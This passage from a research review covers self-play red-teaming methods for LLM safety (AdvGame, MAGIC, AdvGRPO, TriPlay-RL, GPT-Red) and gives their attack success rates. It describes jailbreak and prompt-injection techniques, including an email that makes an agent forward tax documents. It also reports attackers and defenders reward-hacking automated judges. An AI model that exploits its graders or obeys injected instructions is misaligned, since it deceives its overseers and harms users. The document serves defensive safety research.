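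One step of the loop runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of harmful and harmless seeds.
2. Have the averaged attacker write two prompts from each seed.
3. Have the judge check whether each prompt is faithful to its seed.
4. Have the averaged defender write two responses to each faithful prompt, without seeing the seed.
5. Pick the better response to each prompt, by deflection for harmful seeds and compliance for harmless ones. Save the pair for the defender.
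6. If both prompts are faithful, compare their winning responses by the opposite criterion. If only one is faithful, it wins. Save the pair of prompts for the attacker.
7. Update the defender with L_D and the attacker with L_A.
8. Move both averaged copies towards the new weights.

When training ends, the averaged copies become the finished attacker and defender.

Paulus and colleagues state that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, but their argument requires a defender that knows the seed. They argue that the KL penalty gives the defender one best policy for every prompt, whatever the attacker does, and that the attacker then has one best policy against that defender. The defender they train sees only the rewritten prompt and has to guess whether the seed was harmful. The best guess depends on which prompts the attacker tends to write from each kind of seed. They acknowledge in an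 appendix that the equilibrium defender depends on the seed, so the result does not directly describe the model they train.

### Results on Qwen and Llama

Paulus and colleagues trained defenders from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on plain requests from WildJailbreak. The judges had 32 billion parameters for Qwen and 70 billion for Llama. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, on disguised harmful prompts.

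| Model | Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen | Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama | Original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 29.7 |
| Llama | Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama | AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 2.1 |

AdvGame did better than Self-RedTeam in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was DAN on Llama, where the defender still failed on 42% of the prompts.

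The two methods used very different resources. AdvGame's runs could last up to 48 hours on 16 H200 chips, half of which generated text. Liu and colleagues reported runs of less than four hours on much more modest hardware, with a 7-billion-parameter judge. AdvGame produced safer models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate weights or swapped rewards.

AdvGame's advantage also depends on the kind of attack. Paulus and colleagues attacked the finished models with PAIR, TAP and GCG. In PAIR and TAP, a language model keeps revising a prompt after seeing the target's responses. GCG uses gradients to find strings that make the target comply.

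| Model | Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen | Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen | AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama | Original | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama | Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama | AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 |

AdvGame was far safer against readable attacks, but no better overall against GCG, which adds nonsense strings to prompts. This may be because the KL penalty keeps the attacker close to ordinary language, so the defender is never trained on such strings. Paulus and colleagues suggest that developers catch them with a separate filter for improbable text.

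They also compared the Llama defender with three other defences, built on the slightly older Llama 3 8B. Two of these, representation rerouting and latent adversarial training, act on the model's internal activations. AdvGame's ASR was roughly the same as theirs on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, and lower on WildGuardTest's disguised prompts. On DAN, though, all three alternatives had an ASR of 1% or less. LifelongSA, the third defence, was the safest on nearly every test but made the model much less useful.

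### Paired judgements and averaged copies

Two ablations on Qwen had large effects on safety. The figures are again ASR in per cent.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Current models write the training texts | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The judge that scored responses separately gave both players higher rewards during training, even though the finished defender was less safe. Paulus and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Separate scores must be consistent across thousands of unrelated prompts, while a comparison only requires the judge to rank two responses to the same prompt. Paulus and colleagues do not claim that comparisons are always better, and they note that a better reward model might solve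 part of the problem.

The averaged copies had an even larger effect. Without them, the ASR on WildJailbreak was almost six times as high. A model that learns from its own latest texts may overreact to recent changes, and two such models can destabilise each other.

The benefit of averaging did not extend to a different learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several outputs for the same input and gives each a score r. Its advantage is then

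Â = ( r − mean of the group ) / ( standard deviation of the group )

GRPO makes outputs more probable when they score above their group's average. When Paulus and colleagues used it to run AdvGame on Qwen, letting the averaged copies write the training texts raised the attack success rate from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak. GRPO apparently needs texts from the current model, whereas DPO benefits from a source that changes more slowly.

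GRPO's rewards also fluctuated much more during training. The Llama model trained with GRPO had the lowest ASR on most tests, including 0.3% on DAN, but it refused more than half of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

### MAGIC keeps the rewards opposed

Separate models don't require AdvGame's swapped rewards. Wen and colleagues' method, MAGIC, uses GRPO to train two models with the same two opposed reward terms as Self-RedTeam, at h = 1 and f = 0.5, plus a formatting reward for the attacker.

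Wen and colleagues tell the attacker to stay on topic but don't reward it for doing so, and the refusal reward uses the original seed's label. The attacker can exploit this by turning a harmless seed into a harmful request. When the defender answers a faithful, harmless prompt, it gets 1.5 and the attacker gets −1.5. When the defender rightly refuses the harmful version, it gets only 0.5, so the attacker loses only 0.5.

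MAGIC still reduced the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak and from 32.7% to 4.3% on DAN. Self-RedTeam's attack success rates on the same tests were 44.2% and 32.3%.

Wen and colleagues describe MAGIC as a multi-turn framework, but the training algorithm has the attacker rewrite each seed once. They extend it to conversations by instructing the attacker to take the defender's previous replies into account.

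X-Teaming, a system that plans attacks over several turns, tested the defender in conversations. For each of 158 harmful goals, it tried ten strategies of up to three turns each.

| Defender | Goals achieved by at least one strategy | Strategies that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 94.9% | 50.7% |
| Self-RedTeam | 89.9% | 50.4% |
| MAGIC | 85.4% | 43.0% |

The improvement is small next to the gains on single prompts. An attacker with ten strategies could still achieve most of its goals.

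Wen and colleagues did not compare MAGIC with AdvGame, but the two methods can be roughly compared because both papers tested Self-RedTeam's released Qwen model against PAIR and TAP. The MAGIC and AdvGame papers found similar ASRs for that model, at 37.2% and 31.9% respectively for PAIR, and 40.3% and 40.0% for TAP. With MAGIC, the ASR was 25.3% for PAIR and 35.6% for TAP. With AdvGame, it was 7.2% for PAIR and 10.0% for TAP. AdvGame may therefore be the stronger defence against this kind of attack. But the judges and attack settings differed, and the original Qwen model's ASR for TAP was 15 points higher in Wen and colleagues' test.

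### AdvGRPO trains the attacker first

Paulus and colleagues had trouble with GRPO, but *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, Microsoft, June 2026) got it to work with a method called AdvGRPO. The attacker first trains against a fixed GPT-4.1. It then faces a Qwen2.5-7B defender, and the two models take turns training for ten steps at a time. Each role trains a small adapter on a frozen model.

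GPT-4.1 also serves as the judge and gives several scores. For a harmful request, it rates how well the response fulfils the request (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), each from 0 to 10. The attack score is

A = a · (c + d) / 200

The attacker is rewarded for A, and the defender for 1 − A. These rewards are opposites up to a constant, but gibberish doesn't help the attacker, because it does nothing to fulfil the request, so A is close to 0. The gibberish problem therefore arises when zero-sum rewards are combined with a score for the quality of the defence, and disappears if the score measures successful harm instead.

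This kind of score has its own drawback, which is that gibberish and flat refusals earn the defender almost the full reward. A deflection can earn slightly less. For example, if a harmless explanation got 3 for a, 0 for c and 8 for d, A would be 0.12 and the defender would receive 0.88. Bullwinkel and colleagues block one trick directly by setting the defender's reward to zero if it switches to a non-Latin script when the request was in English.

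The attacker gets a second reward, with half the weight, for prompts that are faithful, coherent and in line with its assigned strategy, so the game as a whole is not zero-sum. The harmless half of the defender's training doesn't involve the attacker. It uses ordinary harmless requests and a separate score for helpfulness, so unlike in AdvGame, the defender never practises on harmless requests in disguise.

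Adding the attacker's rewards together before normalising them would let the more variable one dominate. If the attack scores in a group ranged from 0 to 1 and the prompt scores only from 0.80 to 0.84, the prompt scores would hardly matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore normalise each kind of reward within its group, add the weighted results, and normalise the sum across the batch.

The next table gives the ASR in per cent for defenders based on Qwen2.5-7B. The AdvGame figures come from Paulus and colleagues' paper.

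| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |
| AdvGame, 7B attacker | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO matches AdvGame on HarmBench, comes close on WildGuardTest, and is clearly behind on the other two tests. But the same untrained model has a HarmBench ASR of 18.8% in the AdvGRPO paper and 31.6% in Paulus and colleagues' tests. From those starting points, AdvGRPO cut the HarmBench ASR by 75% and AdvGame cut it by 85%. AdvGame also made the larger relative cut on the other three tests, so the match on HarmBench may overstate how well AdvGRPO works compared with AdvGame.

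### Which parts of AdvGRPO mattered

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed three parts of the method one at a time and ran each version with three random seeds. The table shows the average ASR and its standard deviation.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |
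| Turns of one step instead of ten | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |
| No earlier training for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

The full method had the lowest average on every test, apart from a tie on WildGuardTest. Normalising the rewards separately and training the attacker first seem to matter most, and without either of them the WildJailbreak results varied much more from run to run. But with only three runs and standard deviations of 15 to 17 points, an average difference of about 10 points is weak evidence.

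Every version trained stably, so no single one of these three parts explains why GRPO was stable here when Paulus and colleagues had found it erratic. Other possible explanations are the judge, the adapters and the simpler treatment of harmless requests.

### Does a stronger attacker train a better defender?

Replacing the 7B attacker with a 14B one lowered the attack success rate against the defender on all four tests, by 10.5 percentage points on WildJailbreak and 3.4 on HarmBench. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. They explain that blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing new attacks, so an untrained attacker soon stops succeeding and the defender has little left to learn from.

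There is only one run for each attacker size. The changes on WildJailbreak and HarmBench are roughly two to three times the standard deviation in the ablation, so they are probably not due to chance. The changes of 1.7 points on DAN and 0.3 points on WildGuardTest are well within that standard deviation. The defender trained against the larger attacker also refused more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, so part of its added safety may be general caution.

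In an ablation of MAGIC, however, the defender had a lower ASR when it trained against a weaker attacker. Wen and colleagues normally teach the attacker a range of rewriting techniques before the game begins. When they used an ordinary model as the attacker instead, the defender's ASR on WildJailbreak was 8.0%, compared with 19.8% for full MAGIC. The defender trained against the ordinary model too refused more harmless requests. A stronger attacker may therefore help the defender tell harmful and harmless requests apart without always lowering its ASR.

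A strong attacker also needs more than a willingness to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues let each attacker send GPT-4.1 one prompt per HarmBench goal. An abliterated Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 14.0% of the goals, an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B on 29.0%, and the same Qwen model after attacker training on 69.5%.

### Attackers against unfamiliar models

Paulus and colleagues present AdvGame's attacker as a general tool for red-teaming any model, but their evidence for this is limited. They allowed ten attempts at each HarmBench goal and counted a success if any attempt worked. The success rate was 55.6% against the original Qwen model and 34.4% against the original Llama, but the defenders started from these models, so the attackers had trained against them early on. The other targets were defenders from separate training runs, which the attackers had not trained against. Against the Self-RedTeam defenders,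 the success rates were 40.9% for Qwen and 15.9% for Llama. Against defenders from versions of AdvGame that used other learning algorithms, they ranged from 4.2% to 23.8%. All of these targets belonged to the same model families as the defenders used to train the attackers.

Wen and colleagues tested their attacker more widely, with one rewrite for each of 600 harmful requests. The table compares the attacker with Qwen2.5-7B, the model it started from.

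| Target | ASR before attacker training | ASR after attacker training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 31.3% |

The attacker had trained only against a Qwen defender, but its gains carried over to other models, so what it learned was not specific to that defender. The gain was smallest on Gemini, the only commercial system in the test.

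AdvGRPO's 14B attacker succeeded much more often on HarmBench when it could adapt its prompts over several turns. Its success rate was 82.0% against Phi-4-mini, 86.0% against Gemma 2 9B and 88.5% against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 61.0% to 68.5% with a single prompt. AdvGRPO trained its attackers only against a fixed GPT-4.1, so their success on unfamiliar models did not depend on a defender that learned alongside them.

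## Judges, valid attacks and variety of attacks

A self-play run produces far more attacks than anyone can read, so an automated judge scores them, and its mistakes affect what both players learn. In Wang and colleagues' Safety Self-Play system, a harm score that is one point too high adds 0.25 to the attacker's reward and subtracts 0.25 from the defender's.

A judge's false alarms are easier to notice than its misses. When the judge labels a safe response harmful, the attacker writes more prompts like the one that caused the error, and the defender learns to avoid a good answer. A researcher can catch this by reading a sample of the attacker's supposed successes. When the judge misses a harmful response, the defender earns a reward for it, while the attacker earns little or nothing for the prompt and writes fewer like it. Prompts that expose the weakness then disappear from the training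 data, even though the defender still has it.

### Rewards without a real weakness

An attacker can also earn rewards for prompts that reveal nothing about the defender, most simply by changing the request. Self-RedTeam's faithfulness reward detects a change of label but not a change of topic. The attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender kept writing about disinformation campaigns even when the seeds were about other topics.

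Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) also check the topic in *TriPlay-RL*, which trains the judge alongside the attacker and defender. A language model compares each rewritten prompt with the original, and the attacker receives a bonus only if the core meaning and the goal of the attack stay the same. An attacker that changes either one loses the bonus but can keep its other rewards, so the check works only if the bonus is large enough.

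An attack sometimes succeeds only because the grading rule is flawed. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections, which are texts that make a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. In some training tasks, a program checks whether the defender obeyed a rule. One rule banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and an attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. The paper reports that the attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities.

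Their system checks that both the attack and the task are valid before scoring the attack, and an invalid attack receives no reward. Programs and language models check, for instance, that the attack fits the required format and length. The request for Chinese could pass such checks, because the attacker broke no restriction. Only a better rule or a better grading program would keep the defender from learning to read rules far too strictly.

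For jailbreaks, OpenAI's system scores a response by how close it comes to the most harmful possible answer. An attacker could exploit this by pasting in harmful text and asking for a translation, which might score highly but give the user little beyond what they had supplied. The system therefore rejects prompts that contain disallowed content and ask only for a superficial change to it. It also rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation. Because of the first filter, the defender gets no practice at refusing to translate propaganda for a new audience, which is a real misuse.

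### How often judges disagree with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on the same human-labelled responses. The judges define success differently. JailbreakRadar counts incomplete or fictionalised help as success, StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing a response is, and JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer. HarmBench has its own classifier. The other five rely on a general language model, and Mu used the same one for all of them, so differences among these five come mainly from their procedures.

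The first test used 400 responses to five kinds of attack. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, had the lowest F1 score, 81.2 versus 92.5 for JADES.

The second test contained 330 responses, none of them refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench classified 85.5% of the responses correctly, but only 64.7% of those it flagged were real successes. The published rates imply that it flagged about 85 responses, including 30 false alarms, and missed about 18 real jailbreaks. An ASR based on its classifications would be 26%, close to the true 22%, because the two kinds of error largely cancel out. In training, both kinds would distort the reward,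 because the judge would reward 30 prompts that had failed and give no reward to 18 that had worked.

JADES came first on both sets. Its developers also built the first set, which may have favoured it, but JailMeter's developers built the second. Mu did not test WildGuard or Qwen3Guard, the two judges used to train Self-RedTeam.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attack methods against four open models and collected 6,642 human labels. On balanced samples, four judges, including HarmBench's classifier, did only slightly better than chance.

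The sampling explains part of the difference from Mu's results. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The result therefore doesn't mean that judges get half of all responses wrong. It still matters for self-play, because flagged responses are the ones that earn the attacker its reward. By the study's counts, people considered 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmless. (The paper prints the percentages beside these counts the wrong way round.)

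Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, an attack that draws 50 independent safe responses has a 64% chance of at least one false success. One method in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the methods before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. A self-play attacker also makes many attempts, and unlike repeated sampling, it learns which prompts cause false alarms.

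### Did Self-RedTeam only learn to please its judge?

WildGuard supplied the rewards for Self-RedTeam's main results, so the defender might have learned to exploit WildGuard's mistakes. Liu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence against this.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B again with Qwen3Guard as the judge and WildGuard as the tester. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 86.4% to 44.1%, compared with 48.9% after training with WildGuard. Changing the judge improved eight of eleven measures, left one unchanged, and slightly worsened the two that measure benign compliance. The defender trained without WildGuard's rewards thus did better in WildGuard's tests than the one trained with them, which would be surprising if the original gains came from WildGuard's quirks.

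This test cannot rule out mistakes that both judges share. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges it examined shared many mistakes. Three of them were right 51–59% of the time overall, but only 17–30% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have done about as well on those responses as on any others.

The second kind of evidence comes from attacks that adapt to the defender. PAIR and AutoDAN both revise single prompts, and HarmBench's classifier scored their attacks. GPT-4o scored X-Teaming's. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, before and after self-play.

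| Attack | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.7 → 14.8 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 21.8 → 10.8 |
| AutoDAN | 51.8 → 45.2 | 55.5 → 33.6 | 17.0 → 10.5 |
| X-Teaming | 88 → 62 | 88 → 80 | 76 → 66 |

These results are the most convincing of the three, because neither the judges nor the attacks were used in training. But some of the differences are small. X-Teaming used only 50 harmful goals, so the fall from 88% to 80% amounts to four goals.

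Liu and colleagues also cite improvements on XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench, which they describe as scored against predefined labels and not by a safety classifier. But those labels show only whether a prompt is harmful. According to the paper's appendix, a classifier decides whether the response was harmful or a refusal. The benchmarks therefore guard against errors in labelling prompts, but not in labelling responses. On StrongREJECT, however, the ordinary Llama model's rate of safe responses fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

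The three tests together make it unlikely that Self-RedTeam merely exploited WildGuard. None of them used people to label the responses, so they provide less evidence about errors that automated judges share.

### Training the judge as a third player

A fixed judge can become less reliable as the players' texts move away from those it was trained on. TriPlay-RL (Tan et al., ACL 2026) therefore keeps training the judge, called the evaluator. The attacker, defender and evaluator start as copies of the same Qwen3 model and take turns training with GRPO. The 1,800 starting prompts came from combining 200 harmful HarmBench requests with nine rewriting techniques.

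TriPlay-RL's evaluator classifies each response as unsafe, a plain refusal, or safe with useful guidance, which earns the defender −1, 0, or +1 respectively. Self-RedTeam does not reward safe guidance more than refusal.

The evaluator trains on the prompts and responses that the game produces. Several other safety models vote on whether each response is safe, and a second group of models separates plain refusals from useful guidance. The majority vote becomes the evaluator's training label, which gives the evaluator a source of correction outside the game.

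Tan and colleagues used GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, to test the attackers. After 16 iterations, the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate rose from 21.8% to 67.8% against Qwen3-8B, and from 13% to 32% against a version of that model trained on DeepSeek's outputs. The success rate of attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, a benchmark built from regulations and company policies, and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench.

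The evaluators improved less. On a test set of 3,000 responses, their accuracy changed as follows:

| Evaluator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.2% | 56.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | 54.9% | 64.3% |
| 14 billion parameters | 97.0% | 98.2% |

Even after training, the two smaller evaluators gave the wrong label more than a third of the time. Their defenders still became safer on the public benchmarks, so an inaccurate judge can apparently still provide a useful training signal. The largest evaluator was nearly perfect from the start and had little room to improve. Its high score may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers kept only test items on which two labelling methods agreed, which would remove many of the difficult cases.

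A judge that learns from the players' texts can also pick up new errors. Suppose the voting models all miss a certain kind of harmful answer. The judge learns to label it safe, and the defender produces more of it. The next batch of training data therefore contains more examples with that wrong label, which reinforces the mistake. Tan and colleagues warn that errors may grow this way over repeated iterations, and they call for outside validation in high-stakes uses. A changing judge also makes progress harder to track, because a reward of 0.8 may not mean the same thing from one iteration to the next.

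None of the paper's ablations freezes only the evaluator, so it is unclear how much the evaluator's training contributed to the results. To reduce judge errors, AdvGame compares responses in pairs and leaves the judge unchanged.

### Measuring the variety of attacks

An attacker that keeps repeating one attack can pass every validity check, but the defender learns very little from it. Researchers usually measure repetition in two ways.

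Self-BLEU measures repeated wording. It is based on BLEU, a score for how many short runs of words a text shares with a set of reference texts. For a set X of N attacks,

Self-BLEU = (1/N) · Σ BLEU( xᵢ, all other attacks in X )

A high value means that the attacks reuse the same phrases.

Embedding similarity is supposed to measure repeated meaning. A separate model turns each attack x into a list of numbers, φ(x), with similar texts getting similar lists. The similarity of two attacks is

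cos(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′) / ( |φ(x)| · |φ(x′)| )

and researchers average this over pairs of attacks. A lower average means more variety.

The self-play attacks of Liu and colleagues were 17.8% more varied on the embedding measure than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender, but only 4.1% more varied than the untrained model's. The fixed-defender attacker's score fell steadily during training, and this loss of variety probably accounts for most of the 17.8% difference.

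The researchers also had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. If pₖ is the share of attacks that use tactic k, the entropy of the distribution is

H = −Σ pₖ · log₂ pₖ

and 2ᴴ is the effective number of tactics. Four tactics in equal use, for example, give H = 2 and an effective number of 4.

| Measure | Fixed defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
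| Entropy H | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The attacker trained against a fixed defender nearly always placed the request in a detailed context. The self-play attacker used this tactic in 27.6% of its attacks, about as often as it toned down the request's wording or left the harm implied. But these three tactics made up 82% of its attacks, so it relied mostly on a small part of the list of tactics.

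In the published version of the paper, faithfulness fell to about 60% for the attacker trained against a fixed defender. Some of the attacker's success therefore came from replacing the request, and the replacements it used most often made its attacks more alike.

Liu and colleagues also claim that self-play attacks are more novel, based on their higher perplexity. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, so nonsense also has a high perplexity. The paper reports 24.74 for self-play attacks and 8.62 for the fixed-defender attacker, but according to the appendix, 8.62 is the figure for the untrained model. The comparison therefore shows that training changed how the attacker writes, but not that self-play made it more inventive than training against a fixed defender would have.

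### Why a changing defender spreads attacks out

An attacker has no reason to give up its best tactic against a fixed defender, but it may have to vary its tactics if the defender learns to block whatever it sees most. Suppose one tactic starts with a success rate of 60% and another with 50%, and each tactic's success rate falls by 0.4 percentage points for every 1% of attacks that use it. An attacker that used only the first tactic would soon succeed 20% of the time and could do better by switching to the second. Both tactics succeed 35% of the time when the first makes up 62.5% of attacks and the second 37.5%.

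Real training may not settle at such a balance. The attacker could use one tactic until it stops working and then switch to another, so its attacks would look varied over the whole run but repetitive at any given moment. Self-RedTeam's tactic figures come from steps 190 to 200, so they show some variety within a short period.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that updating the defender delays the loss of attack diversity but does not prevent it. After 12 of 24 iterations, the diversity retention score was 0.496 for an attacker facing a fixed defender and 0.891 for one that trained alongside its defender.

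Tava traces the narrowing to a reward that counts only success. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) points out that GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, because it compares attempts within the group. A small number of mixed groups therefore drives each update. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled earlier failures. This advantage persisted after a defender update, so the attacker kept returning to familiar patterns.

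Developers can also encourage variety in other ways. Active Attacks removes the reward for known attacks and resets the attacker, while OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders. TriPlay-RL subtracts a penalty for attacks that resemble previous successes, as measured by both Self-BLEU and embedding similarity. Tan and colleagues tested this penalty with and without training the other two roles. Their variety score runs from 0 to 1, where higher means more varied, and the last two columns give the ASR in per cent.

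| Attacker training | Variety score | Nemotron-Nano-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three roles, with penalty | 0.588 | 85.4 | 6.6 |
| All three roles, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9 | 6.0 |
| Attacker alone, with penalty | 0.156 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Attacker alone, no penalty | 0.004 | 98.2 | 0.2 |

Training the other roles increased variety far more than the penalty did, even though the variety score uses the same two measures as the penalty. The experiment can't separate the effect of a changing defender from that of a changing evaluator.

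### Different wording, same weakness

Low Self-BLEU shows only that attacks use different words. An attacker can paraphrase one successful prompt hundreds of times, and a defender that learns to recognise the underlying trick will block them all. Embeddings are less sensitive to synonyms, but they depend strongly on subject matter, so the same trick applied to a question about weapons and a question about fraud can look like two very different attacks.

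Sorting attacks by tactic comes closer to what developers need to know, but it also has limits. GPT-4o could assign each attack only one tactic from the existing list, so it could not add a category for a new tactic. Two tactics may also work for the same reason. For instance, toning down a request and leaving its harm implied could both succeed because the defender gives too much weight to alarming words.

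An attacker can also score well on variety by writing many different prompts that don't work. Tava found that successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks.

A more direct test is to repair the weaknesses that one set of attacks exposes and see whether another set still works. Yun and colleagues did this by testing each method's attacks on defenders trained with the other method's prompts. Trying the attacks on other models also helps. In the TriPlay-RL experiment, the least varied attacker beat Nemotron-Nano 98.2% of the time but Llama only 0.2% of the time, so it had learned little more than how to exploit one weak model.

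## Self-play against prompt injection at production scale

In most self-play research, the attacker plays a user who wants harmful help, but with prompt injection the user is usually innocent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of a person who asks an AI agent to summarise their unread emails, one of which contains instructions to forward the person's tax documents to an outside address. Training the agent to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much here, because the user's request is harmless and the agent should carry it out.

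### How the game changes for an agent

An agent is a language model that does a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or an email account, and reading what they return. OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy that ranks system messages first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally anything a tool returns. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker usually writes the user's message and tries to override the system message or the developer's instructions. In an indirect one, the attacker's text reaches the agent through a web page, file or email.

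In the indirect version of the game, the attacker edits one untrusted item. The defender has to ignore the instructions planted there and still finish its task, which may require other information from the same item. Wallace and colleagues set the rewards separately for each kind of task, but a simplified version with one point for success shows the structure:

| What the agent does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
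|---|---|---|
| Ignores the injection and finishes the task | 1 point lost to the defender: 0 | 1 |
| Ignores the injection but fails the task | 0 | 0 |
| Carries out the injected instructions | 1 | 0 |

The second row makes the game non-zero-sum. It also rules out the easiest defence, which is to refuse everything. An agent that refused to open any email would resist every injection sent by email but receive no reward, whereas a chat model that refuses everything is at least safe.

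Direct injections are closer to a zero-sum game. The developer's message might tell the defender never to reveal a PIN, and a program then checks whether the defender revealed it. In such cases, the attacker's and defender's rewards are often symmetric.

### Forerunners of GPT-Red

OpenAI first described a trained injection attacker in December 2025. It used reinforcement learning to train the attacker against the agent in the ChatGPT Atlas browser, which reads web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf. The attacker could send a draft injection to a simulator, which ran the browser agent on the draft and returned the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again. OpenAI does not show the agent's full reasoning to users, so outside attackers have less information.

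In one attack the attacker found, an email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. Other attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacker, giving priority to attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. The company published no success rates, and it described a repeated cycle of finding and fixing weaknesses rather than a game in which both models learn at once.

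Another forerunner is *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025), by Wang et al. (not the Safety Self-Play team). It trains agents against a population of attackers, so that an agent cannot do well by adapting to a single opponent. Ma and colleagues had earlier used populations in the same way for chat models.

### What GPT-Red can see and change

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026. Where the Atlas attacker had one kind of target, GPT-Red trains on many kinds of agent and task, under rules that are meant to describe a realistic attacker:

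- GPT-Red can change a single tool result or a small set of ordinary files. It cannot change privileged files, such as the one in which a user keeps standing instructions for the agent.
- It usually sees the user's latest message and the original version of the item it will edit.
- It can query the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it sees everything the defender did in response, and often the probabilities the defender gave to each token.
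- It receives a goal, such as stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code or deleting a directory.

In some ways this attacker is stronger than a real one, because it sees the target's token probabilities, which a real attacker rarely would. But a real attacker could plant text in several places at once, which these rules don't allow.

The researchers get most of their training tasks by converting tasks they already use to teach models ordinary skills. To convert a task, they interrupt the defender at a tool call and let the attacker edit part of the result. The tasks cover web browsing, email and calendar services, tools defined by outside developers, and programming. As OpenAI adds tasks for new skills to its ordinary training, it can convert those too.

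Some injections are images. GPT-Red can use an image generator and must submit a finished picture, such as an advertisement on a web page or a scanned receipt. If the picture replaces one that the defender needs, it must preserve the facts required for the user's task, because otherwise the defender would fail for reasons unrelated to the injection.

### Trying out attacks on the defender

GPT-Red works in a terminal, where it writes its attack to a file. A tool inserts the file's contents at the chosen place, runs the defender, and returns the result with feedback from automated judges. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again.

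The attacker can also write programs that produce and test many variants at once, so it doesn't have to read every attempt in full. In one task, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. Some tasks let it build an attack over several turns of conversation.

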